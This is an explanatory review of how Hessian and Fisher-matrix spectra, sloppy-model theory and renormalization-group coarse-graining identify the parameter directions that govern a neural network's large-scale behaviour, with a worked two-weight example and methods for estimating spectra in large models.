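# Which parameters determine the large-scale behaviour of a trained neural network

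## What does it mean for a parameter to matter to a network's large-scale behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and another parameter, called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Large networks have billions or trillions of parameters. Some changes to them immediately ruin the network, while others, including quite large ones, leave its behaviour almost the same. Telling these changes apart is a form of sensitivity analysis, a field that developed around models with far fewer parameters.

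Most of the networks discussed here output probabilities. An image classifier gives one for each class, and a language model gives one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a single number that measures how wrong these outputs are during training. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.5 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.69 on that example, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Networks that predict a quantity often use half the squared error instead. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) treats both losses in the same way, because squared error is also a negative log-probability if one reads the network's output as the centre of a bell curve.

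A network's large-scale behaviour is its behaviour summarised over many inputs, such as its average loss, its output probabilities across a test set, or its score on a task. The value of one internal unit on one input, by contrast, is fine detail.

### Matters to what, on which inputs, for how large a change

A parameter matters only with respect to a particular observable, the measured quantity that defines which behaviour one means. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues ask analysts to state the sensitivity of "what" to "what" before they interpret any result. The observable is the first "what". The parameters that matter can differ between observables, even for the same network. For example, a classifier's accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a change of parameters can shift every output probability without changing the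 accuracy.

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) studied a model of the three-cell nerve circuit behind a crab's feeding rhythm. They measured how sensitive the period of the rhythm was to twenty ion-channel parameters, then did the same for the share of each period that a given neuron spends firing. The spread of sensitivities was much the same for both observables, but this doesn't show whether both were most sensitive to the same combinations of parameters.

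Whether a parameter matters depends on the inputs as much as on the observable. Razavi and colleagues give the example of a snowmelt parameter in a river-flow model, which has no influence in periods without snow but dominates in the melting season. Someone who tested the model only on summer data would conclude that the parameter could safely be fixed at any value. Similarly, a weight that affects only how a language model handles French would look unimportant on an English test set.

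Whether a parameter matters also depends on the size of the change. A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, but a parameter that can be changed slightly without harm may ruin the network's behaviour when changed more. Razavi and colleagues note that analysts generally overlook the choice of perturbation size, although it can profoundly affect the results.

### Why directions and not single weights

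Parameters compensate for one another. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a sum of decaying exponentials, such as the total radiation from a mixture of substances with unknown decay rates. Any one rate is hard to determine from the total alone, because slower decay in one substance offsets faster decay in others. The data still constrain the rates jointly, so changing them all at once in the wrong proportions spoils the fit.

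The natural unit is a parameter direction, a combination of parameters changed together in fixed proportions. A single weight is the special case in which all the other proportions are zero. The important directions generally do not line up with single weights, and there is no reason they should. Bauer and colleagues point to a genetic network in the developing fly where some combinations of parameters can vary freely. This does not make the genes dispensable, because knocking out a whole gene does damage that no readjustment of the rest can repair.

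### The Hessian and the Fisher matrix

Two matrices measure how much a small step in each direction changes the behaviour. They belong to different observables.

For the loss L, write θ for the list of all parameters and d for a small change to it. Then

L(θ + d) = L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀH d + smaller terms,

where g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero and the Hessian term is what remains. The eigenvectors of H are mutually perpendicular directions whose effects on the loss do not mix, and a step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λε². Bauer and colleagues compare the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters in place. Because the cost goes with the square of the step, the tolerable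 step goes with 1/√λ. In their crab circuit the eigenvalues span a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations of parameters can vary a hundred thousand times as far as others for the same loss of performance.

The Fisher information matrix, or Fisher matrix for short, takes the output probabilities themselves as the observable. To compute it, one takes an input x, draws an answer y from the network's own probabilities p(y|x, θ), and forms the gradient of log p(y|x, θ) with respect to the parameters. The product of this gradient with its own transpose is a matrix, and F is the average of that matrix over answers and inputs:

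F = E[∇log p(y|x, θ) ∇log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ].

Its meaning comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easily one could tell two probability distributions apart from samples. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. For the network before and after a small change d, averaged over inputs, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* gives

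KL = ½ dᵀF d + terms of third order in d.

There is no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at d = 0. This is true at every setting of the parameters, trained or untrained, so F never has a negative eigenvalue. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues anywhere except at a minimum.

The two matrices are closely related. When the loss is a negative log-probability, both are averages of the same second derivatives; the Hessian uses the answers in the data and the Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the network. They therefore coincide when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, put the relation in a form that also covers imperfect fits. They split the Hessian into two parts,

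H = G + R.

G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs with the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. R contains the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by a prediction error. For squared error and for the usual classification loss, G equals the Fisher matrix. In the classification case, this is because the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's raw outputs depends only on the output probabilities, a fact that *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses, so G does not depend on the labels. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix therefore differ only by R, which shrinks as the errors shrink.

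How small R is depends on the network. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) drops R for a language model on the grounds that per-token errors are small near a well-trained solution. This is reasonable to expect, but language is unpredictable enough that the error on any single token may not be small.

A third matrix, the confusingly named "empirical Fisher", uses the labels in the data instead of answers drawn from the network. It takes little extra computation because training already computes the gradients it needs, but Kunstner and colleagues show that it does not in general capture curvature. They warn that studies that use it in place of the Hessian may reach wrong conclusions about networks.

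### A network with two weights

We can show all of this with a two-layer network small enough to work out by hand. Let f(x) = abx, with a = 3 and b = 1. The first layer multiplies the input by b, and the second multiplies the result by a. Suppose the data follow y = 3x exactly, so the network fits them perfectly.

For a prediction with Gaussian noise, each input contributes to the Fisher matrix the outer product of the gradient of f with itself, divided by the noise variance, as in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026). Take the variance to be 1. The gradient of abx with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), or x times (b, a), and so

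F = E[x²] (b, a)(b, a)ᵀ.

With a = 3 and b = 1, F is E[x²] times the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 9). Multiplying that matrix by the vector (1, 3) gives (10, 30), which is ten times the vector. Multiplying it by (3, −1) gives zero. F therefore has eigenvalue 10 E[x²] along (b, a) and eigenvalue 0 along (a, −b).

Testing each weight alone gives the diagonal entries, 1 and 9. Individually, b does matter nine times as much as a, and neither is free, but these tests miss the free combination. The eigenvalue depends on the data through the factor E[x²]. Inputs ten times as large make it a hundred times as large, and if every input were zero, neither weight would matter. The result also depends on the observable. If we measured the intermediate value bx instead of the output, a would be the free parameter and only b would matter.

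A finite step along the free direction leads to a = 3 + 3t and b = 1 − t, so the product becomes 3(1 + t)(1 − t) = 3(1 − t²). A step of the same length along (b, a) leads to a = 3 + t and b = 1 + 3t, so the product becomes 3 + 10t + 3t².

| t | Product ab along (a, −b) | Product ab along (b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2.9997 | 3.1003 |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 4.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 |

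The contrast is enormous for small steps. But at t = 1, moving along the "free" direction has brought b to 0, so the network outputs zero for every input. The loss along this line is 4.5 E[x²] t⁴, and the matrix of second derivatives at t = 0 does not capture a fourth-power term. A zero eigenvalue shows only that moving in that direction leaves the output unchanged to first order.

Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number keeps the weights on the curve ab = 3 and leaves this network's output unchanged on every input. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) studies this rescaling as a symmetry of two-layer linear networks, and larger networks have symmetries of the same kind. The direction (a, −b) is tangent to the curve at the starting point, so a small step along it barely changes the function,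 but a larger step leaves the curve and changes it noticeably. Longer chains of single weights behave similarly. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) proves that the Hessian of a chain of any length has only one nonzero eigenvalue at a minimum, so a chain of a hundred weights has one direction with curvature and ninety-nine without.

Because the fit is perfect, the Hessian here equals the Fisher matrix. Suppose instead that the data followed y = 2x while the weights stayed at 3 and 1. The Fisher matrix would not change, since it does not depend on the labels. The Hessian of half the squared error would become E[x²] times the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (4, 9), whose eigenvalues are about 10.7 and −0.66. The large eigenvalue has barely changed, but the zero eigenvalue has become negative because moving along that direction now reduces the error. The empirical Fisher fails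 when the fit is perfect, because every gradient of the loss is then zero, which makes the matrix zero and all directions look free.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

A direction is stiff if its eigenvalue is large, meaning that a small change along it alters the observable a great deal, and sloppy if its eigenvalue is so small that even a large change hardly alters the observable. The terms come from systems biology, where, as *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, researchers built large systems of equations for protein and gene regulation with many unknown rate constants. In the models that Transtrum and colleagues review, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before it by a roughly constant factor. No natural boundary therefore separates stiff from sloppy directions, and any count of "important" directions depends on a chosen threshold. Physicists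 make a related distinction between relevant and irrelevant directions, based on whether an effect grows or shrinks as one describes the system more coarsely.

Eigenvalues also depend on how one writes the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing the unit of a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies a row and a column of the Fisher matrix by 1,000, which alters the eigenvalues without changing any prediction. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues can differ even without a change of units. The weights (3, 1) and (30, 0.1) give the same function, but the nonzero eigenvalue, (a² + b²) E[x²], is 10 E[x²] for the first pair and about 900 E[x²] for the second.

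Whether the path ab = 3 is curved also depends on the coordinates. If the parameters are the logarithms of a and b, the path is a straight line, and a step of any length along it leaves the product ab unchanged. An eigenvalue spectrum therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the network, so comparing raw eigenvalues between two networks can mislead.

### Local and global sensitivity analysis

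In sensitivity analysis, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are called local methods because they measure sensitivity near one setting of the parameters. Specialists tend to think poorly of local methods for ranking a model's parameters in general. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, recommend global methods, which attribute the uncertainty in an output to the inputs across their entire range.

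The crudest approach varies one factor at a time and holds the rest fixed, so it cannot detect interactions. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, reports that such a design explores at most 0.25 per cent of a ten-dimensional parameter space. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are also local, but they treat parameters jointly. Their off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of parameters act together, and those entries revealed the free direction (a, −b).

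The best-known global measure is the Sobol' index. For each value of a parameter, one can average the output over all the other parameters. The parameter's first-order index is the variance of this average across the parameter's values, divided by the output's total variance. The total-order index also includes the parameter's interactions with the others. The two indices can differ greatly. If a and b in the two-weight network vary independently around zero, both first-order indices are zero, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

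The most obvious obstacle to using such methods on networks is the number of runs they need. The standard procedure takes N(d + 2) runs of the model for d parameters and N samples. According to Razavi and colleagues, about 70 per cent of applications in earth and environmental modelling involve twenty factors or fewer, which means at most 22,000 runs with N = 1,000. A network with a million parameters would need about a billion runs, each a pass over a test set. By contrast, the software that trains networks computes the derivatives with respect to all parameters at once, using a few times as much computation as one run.

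Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, have since raised this limit with a method whose number of runs does not grow with the number of parameters. It reuses one set of random samples, sorting them into bins separately for each parameter. They applied it to networks on simulated analog hardware, which stores weights as electrical conductances and cannot set them precisely. In a small network that detects bright spots in satellite images, 209 of 10,696 weights had a detectable effect on the average predicted brightness, and their indices summed to 0.96. In an image classifier with 174,128 weights, hardware errors cut the accuracy from 88.9 per cent to about 68. After 750,000 random samples, 1,205 weights had detectable effects, and their indices summed to only 0.28. Most of the variation in accuracy therefore came from interactions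 or from effects too small to detect individually. The method estimates only the first-order effect of each weight, so it cannot identify any interacting combinations.

A global analysis also needs a range or a probability distribution for every parameter, a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. An expert can supply a plausible range for a rate constant or a soil property, but the plausible range for a network's weight depends on the other weights. If all the weights vary independently over wide ranges, nearly every sample is a network that cannot do the task, and the average describes those networks rather than the trained one. Portone and colleagues avoid this problem because their hardware supplies a definite distribution of errors around the trained values, which makes their analysis global only within that neighbourhood.

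Some global methods do rank directions. The active subspace method, which *Global Activity Scores* (2025) builds on, finds the dominant directions by averaging products of the gradients of a model's output over the parameter space. The Fisher matrix is a similar average of products of gradients, but taken over inputs and outputs, with the parameters fixed at their trained values. This makes it feasible to compute for a network, but the matrix only describes the effects of small changes around those values.

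## Why do a few parameter combinations govern large-scale behaviour in physical models?

The Fisher matrix shows which directions are stiff, but it does not explain why a model with many parameters should have only a few stiff directions. Physicists can explain this for some physical models. Liquids differ enormously in their molecules, yet Transtrum and colleagues point out that a liquid's behaviour depends only on its density and viscosity over lengths and times much larger than molecular ones. Physicists derive such results by coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still predicts the chosen observables. Researchers looking for something similar in neural networks take these derivations as their standard.

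### One step of the renormalization group

The renormalization group (RG) is a method for tracking how a model's parameters change under repeated coarse-graining. In each step, we remove the finest variables, for example by averaging over them, and rescale lengths to restore the original apparent resolution. We then find the parameter values that would make a model of the original form behave like the coarser system.

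A random walk is simple enough to show the whole procedure, and Raju, Machta and Sethna (2018), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, work it out exactly. A particle makes a random jump at regular intervals. The distribution of its jumps has a mean, called the drift, and a width. Further parameters describe its shape, such as the skew (how lopsided it is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). To remove the fine variables, record the particle's position only after every n jumps. Each recorded jump is now the sum of n original ones and spreads √n times as far, so the rescaling divides all distances by √n. If we number the parameters μ = 1 for drift, 2 for width, 3 for skew and 4 for kurtosis, the step multiplies parameter μ by

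n^(1 − μ/2).

For n = 100, the drift grows tenfold, the width stays the same, the skew falls to a tenth of its original value, and the kurtosis falls to a hundredth. After enough steps, a driftless walk is indistinguishable from one whose jumps follow a bell curve. The RG step leaves the bell curve unchanged, which makes it a fixed point.

Near any fixed point, one can usually find combinations of parameters, written u, that do not mix with one another. If a step shrinks lengths by a factor b, each combination changes as

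u′ = b^y u.

A direction is relevant if its exponent y is positive, so its effect grows with repeated coarse-graining. It is irrelevant if y is negative and marginal if y is zero. In the random walk, b is √n and y is 2 − μ, so the drift is relevant, the width is marginal and everything else is irrelevant.

Systems that differ only in irrelevant directions come to look alike, which physicists call universality. Transtrum and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of particles, one hopping according to a triangular pattern and the other according to a square one. The clouds have visibly different shapes after one hop, but they become indistinguishable after several because the two patterns have the same mean and spread.

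### Seven hopping parameters

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) examines how this loss of detail appears in the Fisher matrix. In its first model, particles move along a line of sites. At each time step, a particle stays put or hops up to three sites in either direction, and each of these seven possibilities has its own parameter, initially 1/7. The parameters need not add up to one, so changing them can create or destroy particles. All particles start at one site, and the observable is the density at every site after t steps.

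After one step, the density j sites from the start equals the parameter for a hop of j sites, so each measurement depends on only one parameter. If the measurement error is the same everywhere, the Fisher matrix is the identity, so all seven eigenvalues are 1 and no direction is stiffer than any other.

Later densities come from applying the hopping pattern repeatedly. To see the effect, think of the pattern as a sum of waves of different wavelengths. Every time step multiplies each wave by its amplitude in the pattern. The longest waves have an amplitude close to 1 and survive, but a shorter wave with an amplitude of 0.5 falls below one per cent of its original strength in seven steps. What remains depends mainly on the total number of particles, their mean position and their spread. For late times and no drift, Machta and colleagues find that the eigenvalues scale as

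λₙ ∼ t² (Dt/N²)^(−n − 1/2), n = 0, 1, 2, …,

where D is the variance of a single hop and N is the longest possible hop. Each eigenvalue is therefore smaller than the one before by a factor of about Dt/N². This factor is the square of a ratio between two lengths, the distance √(Dt) over which the particles have spread and the length N of the longest hop. The hierarchy steepens as the ratio grows.

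The first eigenvalue, for particle creation, grows as t^(3/2), and the second, for drift, grows as t^(1/2), so both parameters become easier to measure over time. The eigenvalue for the diffusion constant falls as t^(−1/2), the one for skew falls as t^(−3/2), and later ones fall even faster. Within seven steps, the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude.

The three leading directions correspond to the three terms of the diffusion equation (creation, drift and spread), which is the standard large-scale description of such motion. The result also explains why the equation needs no higher terms. Creation and drift can be absent, but random motion always has some spread, which outweighs every higher term at late times.

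### A magnet with thirteen parameters

Diffusion is a fairly easy case because small fluctuations average out. Machta and colleagues therefore also studied the Ising model of a magnet, in which fluctuations can be large at every scale. It is a square grid of "spins", each either +1 or −1. A configuration of spins has a probability proportional to e^(−H), with

H = Σ θ_μ Φ_μ.

One of the Φs is the sum of all the spins, and its parameter is the magnetic field. Each of the others sums the products of pairs of spins at a given separation, and its parameter is the strength of the coupling between those spins. The version they studied has thirteen parameters and a 64 by 64 grid of spins. Its Fisher matrix consists of the covariances ⟨Φ_μΦ_ν⟩ − ⟨Φ_μ⟩⟨Φ_ν⟩, which they estimated from simulated configurations.

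The magnet is at its critical point, the temperature at which patches of aligned spins occur in all sizes. When every spin is observed, two eigenvalues are already large because the big patches respond strongly to the magnetic field and to the distance from the critical temperature. The other eigenvalues are similar in size to one another, so there is no long hierarchy.

They then reduced the observed sites in a checkerboard pattern, first to half, then to a quarter, and so on. The simulated magnet and its thirteen parameters stayed the same throughout. To compute the new Fisher matrix, they held the observed spins fixed, resampled the hidden ones many times and averaged each Φ over the resampled configurations. The entries of the new matrix are the covariances of these averages.

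The two large eigenvalues hardly changed, while the others shrank at the rates that RG theory predicts. The fit used exponents of 0, −2 and −4, which means that each halving of the number of observed sites divides the corresponding eigenvalues by 2, 8 and 32. Observing only one site in sixteen would therefore divide them by 16, 4,096 and about a million.

The hierarchy therefore comes from coarsening the observations. Predicting how neighbouring spins line up requires many of the parameters that can be ignored when studying large patches. The same should hold for a neural network. Average loss is already a coarse observable, and a hierarchy in its Hessian need not appear when the observables are the values of individual units.

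Tomiya (2026), in *Information geometry of continuum limits in lattice field theory*, found the same dependence in a solvable model from particle physics, the Gross–Neveu model on a grid. Physicists recover a theory of continuous space from such a model by letting the grid spacing go to zero. Infinitely many parameter directions change only how the grid represents the particles' motion. When Tomiya included only long-distance fluctuations in the Fisher matrix, these directions shrank away relative to the others, leaving the two parameters of the continuous theory. When the matrix included all fluctuations down to the grid spacing, these directions shrank no faster than a direction that matters. The one exception among the eight directions tested numerically became equivalent to changing an existing coupling.

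### Finding the directions that do not shrink

Eigenvalues depend on how one writes the parameters, which makes them an awkward basis for a general theory. Strandkvist, Chvykov and Tikhonov (2020), in *Beyond RG*, note that the use of Fisher eigenvalues in earlier work on sloppy models caused some confusion for this reason. Raju and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the Fisher matrix as a measure of distance. Two nearby models are far apart if data can easily distinguish them, and this distance is the same in any coordinates. Writing g for the Fisher matrix, they give its rate of change under coarse-graining as

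Σ_α (β_α ∂_α g_μν + g_αν ∂_μ β_α + g_μα ∂_ν β_α) − L ∂g_μν/∂L.

Here β is the velocity at which the RG moves the parameters, and L is the system size in units of the finest observed length. The first term accounts for how g varies with the parameters. The next two describe how the flow moves neighbouring models apart or together, and the last subtracts the information lost because fewer data points remain.

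In the random walk, the step multiplies parameter μ by n^(1 − μ/2), which contributes a factor of n^(2 − μ) to the information. Recording only every n-th position leaves 1/n as many data points. The information about parameter μ therefore changes by a factor of

n^(1 − μ).

With n = 100, the thinned record keeps all the information about the drift, a hundredth of the information about the width, and a ten-thousandth of the information about the skew. It keeps all the drift information because estimating the drift takes only the first and last positions, which thinning preserves. In the hopping model, information about the drift increased because the experiment became longer. Here the same recording contains fewer points, so information can only stay the same or fall.

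A relevant parameter thus grows under the RG, while the information about it is only preserved. Raju and colleagues extend the argument to magnets and similar systems near a critical point. They conclude that one should be able to measure the temperature and magnetic field about as well from some of the spins as from all of them. This requires the observed spins to be closer together than the distance over which spins are correlated.

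The match between relevant directions and those about which information does not shrink has limits. The derivation assumes that the RG changes the parameters linearly, which is not always possible. The scaling formula of Machta and colleagues also implies that information does shrink for a weakly relevant direction, with y between zero and half the number of spatial dimensions. Both of the Ising model's relevant directions are strong enough that information about them does not shrink.

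Raju and colleagues suggest that the same test could identify relevant directions where no explicit RG procedure exists. The test is to coarsen the observations and look for directions along which the Fisher information does not fall. This requires a model and a way to observe it less finely, but no formula for the parameters of a coarser model. Comparing the information along each direction before and after coarsening is safer than ranking the final eigenvalues, because the ratio of the two values does not depend on the units of the parameters.

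Strandkvist and colleagues develop this idea for systems that do not look similar at different scales. They choose a question rather than a scale, then steadily increase the measurement errors of predictions that do not bear on it. This changes the Fisher matrix in a way that generally cannot be reproduced by moving the parameters. With seven parameters, for example, the matrix has 28 independent entries, but a flow of the parameters has only seven components. The RG succeeds because a coarsened magnet keeps the same general form. Their framework does not need this property, although they have not applied it to a concrete system that lacks it.

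### Sloppy models without an RG

Long hierarchies also appear in models that have no known RG procedure. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. They measured sensitivity to relative changes in each parameter, so units made no difference. All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, and few of the eigenvectors lined up with single parameters.

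One of the models describes how cells respond to growth factors. Its 48 parameters had been fitted to 68 data points, which left each parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The fitted model still predicted precisely how a particular protein would respond when a drug blocked part of the network. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that matching this precision by measuring parameters directly would require knowing each of the 24 parameters involved in the prediction to within about 25 per cent. Leaving even one poorly measured would usually ruin the prediction. The fit did better because it constrained the stiff combinations, even though the individual parameters remained uncertain.

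Such a model can sometimes be simplified without an RG. Transtrum and colleagues describe a procedure that follows the sloppiest direction until some parameters reach an extreme value, such as infinity. They then replace the model with the simpler one that holds in that limit. For instance, two constants in a reaction may both become infinite while their ratio stays finite, and the ratio then replaces them. They refit the simpler model and repeat the procedure. This reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 29 differential equations to 6. The smaller model fits the same data and is no longer sloppy.

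Part of the explanation may be that the predictions are smooth. A smooth curve that must pass through a few given points has little freedom between them, and each additional point reduces that freedom. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that, for a broad class of models fitted by least squares, sufficiently smooth predictions can vary widely in only a few ways. This argument does not require a physical scale, but it also does not give renormalization-group exponents or show which mechanisms one can ignore.

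### Sloppy does not mean unidentifiable

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that data can still determine the parameters of a sloppy model, and they distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its parameters, and practically identifiable if realistic data determine them well enough. Transtrum, Hart and Qiu (2014), in *Information topology identifies emergent model classes*, relate both to the Fisher matrix. Perfect data determine the parameters at least locally when the matrix has no zero eigenvalue. With realistic data, the uncertainty along a direction in parameter space depends on the size of its eigenvalue.

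Sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues. Suppose two parameter combinations, expressed as logarithms, have eigenvalues of 10¹² and 10⁴. The ratio is a hundred million, so the model is very sloppy. But the uncertainty in each combination is about one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so even the sloppier one has an error of only about one per cent.

Chis and colleagues tested six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter growth-factor model, and found all of them at least locally structurally identifiable. They then simulated experiments on a chain of 14 biochemical reactions with 16 parameters. The eigenvalues spanned about twenty orders of magnitude when they measured only the first and last substances, and about six when they measured all of them. Experiments chosen to be as informative as possible reduced the average uncertainty to 4.7 per cent and the largest to 10.5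 per cent, but the model remained sloppy.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Gutenkunst and colleagues had said that fits often leave parameters poorly determined, and that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce a sloppy spectrum. The evidence on identifiability also comes from an ideal setting, because Chis and colleagues fitted models to data generated from those same models. Models of real systems omit details, and White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, warn that experiments chosen to determine every parameter may make those details matter, in which case the model no longer fits.

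The same distinction applies to networks. In the two-weight network, multiplying a by a number and dividing b by the same number changes no output, so no amount of data could determine the weights separately. Moving along a sloppy direction does change the outputs. Whether that change can be ignored depends on its absolute size and the precision needed, and eigenvalue ratios give neither.

### A scale to coarsen along

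The hopping model has an obvious order from fine to coarse in time, and the magnet has one in the distance between observed spins. Machta and colleagues trace the hierarchy to the ratio between the scale of the microscopic rules and that of the observations. When these scales are far apart, which physicists call a separation of scales, microscopic details affect the coarse observables almost entirely through a few combinations of parameters, such as the drift and the diffusion constant. Machta and colleagues add that the scales are not always so clearly separated in many other sciences.

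A neural network has no obvious scale of this kind. Two spins on a grid are a definite distance apart, but the units in an ordinary layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, together with their weights, does not change the network's function, so there are no neighbours to average over. The magnet is also far more uniform, because its thirteen parameters apply across the whole grid of 4,096 spins, whereas each weight in an ordinary layer belongs to one connection. Anyone applying the RG to a network must first decide what to use in place of length or time.

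## How is sensitivity measured in a network with millions of parameters, and what is found?

Researchers can measure a network's sensitivities without deciding what corresponds to length or time, but the matrices involved are very large. ResNet20, a small image classifier with twenty layers, has about 270,000 parameters, so its Fisher matrix has about 73 billion entries and would take about 290 gigabytes to store. The matrix for a language model with 168 million parameters would take more than 100 petabytes. The methods below estimate the matrix's spectrum (its full set of eigenvalues) without constructing the full matrix.

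### Samples in place of parameters

Bauer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of ResNet20 from n = 1,500 images, each of which could belong to any of 10 classes. For every image and class, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of that class and multiplies it by the square root of the probability. The resulting 15,000 vectors are the columns of a matrix A with 270,000 rows, and

F ≈ (1/n) A Aᵀ.

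Multiplying in the other order gives AᵀA, which has only 15,000 rows and columns and fits in one gigabyte. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as AAᵀ. If AᵀAv = λv with λ ≠ 0, then multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av), so Av is an eigenvector of AAᵀ.

The probabilities always add up to one, so the ten vectors for one image are not independent and supply at most nine directions. The estimate therefore has at most 13,500 nonzero eigenvalues. The other 256,500 or more are zero because the sample is small, so they don't show which directions are free. Bauer and colleagues did find that the spectrum settled quickly as they added images, which supports the part they plotted.

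The printed formula for the estimate leaves out the probability weight, although the paper's definition of the Fisher matrix includes it. It is unclear whether the calculation left it out too. If it did, classes to which the network assigns almost no probability counted as much as the most likely one, and the published spectrum is not quite that of the Fisher matrix.

In *PhysGuard*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method layer by layer to neural operators, which are networks used in place of slow physical simulations. They shifted the weights of one such network slightly along the leading eigenvectors, or stiff directions, and measured the spatial scale of the change in its output. These directions were strongly associated with broad patterns, such as vortices, rather than fine fluctuations. This is unusually direct evidence that stiff directions control large-scale behaviour.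 However, broad patterns also dominate the simulations that the network learned from, and the eigenvectors came from the empirical Fisher matrix, which is less reliable.

### Products in place of the matrix

The samples-by-samples matrix becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of classes, as in a language model, where every possible next token counts as one. The alternative is to multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

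Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, with a = 3, b = 1, E[x²] = 1 and data that follow y = 3x, raising b by ε = 0.1 with a fixed gives the gradient (0.33, 0.9), and lowering b by the same amount gives (−0.27, −0.9). Dividing the difference by 2ε = 0.2 gives (3, 9), the second column of the Hessian, which is the Hessian's product with the vector (0, 1). Software can also compute such products exactly, with about as much computation as a few gradients.

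*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used finite differences because they work on models whose parameters are split across many processors. If the step size ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. On Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters, isolated large eigenvalues stood out when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

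Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the spectrum of H from these products. It starts with a random vector and multiplies it by H. It then removes the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, rescales the remainder to length one and multiplies by H again. After m rounds, the overlaps between the vectors and their products form an m-by-m matrix, which is small enough to diagonalise. Each eigenvalue of this small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of its eigenvector estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues in that group, because a random starting vector overlaps about equally, on average, with every eigenvector of H. In a network with 168 million parameters, a fraction of 0.001 is about 168,000 eigenvalues.

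Running more rounds lets the method resolve smaller eigenvalues. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give the rule of thumb that m rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They ran 1,200 rounds on a model with 168 million parameters, enough to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, so the method finds the same eigenvalue again. To prevent these spurious copies, known as ghosts, Meterez and colleagues stored every vector and repeatedly removed the overlaps, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 processors.

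Measurements of the largest models have used far fewer rounds. *HessFormer* (2025) reports a spectrum for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but could not go beyond ten rounds because of ghosts. Granziol and Juarev also used ten rounds on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. By the same rule of thumb, ten rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, so these spectra give little information about sloppy directions. The 120-billion-parameter model's spectrum included very large negative eigenvalues, which means the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the test text.

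### As many stiff directions as classes

In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessian spectra for small networks. Behrooz Ghorbani, Vardan Papyan and others then applied Lanczos quadrature to larger image classifiers. Meterez and colleagues report that several of these studies found a bulk of small eigenvalues and a few outliers, about one per class.

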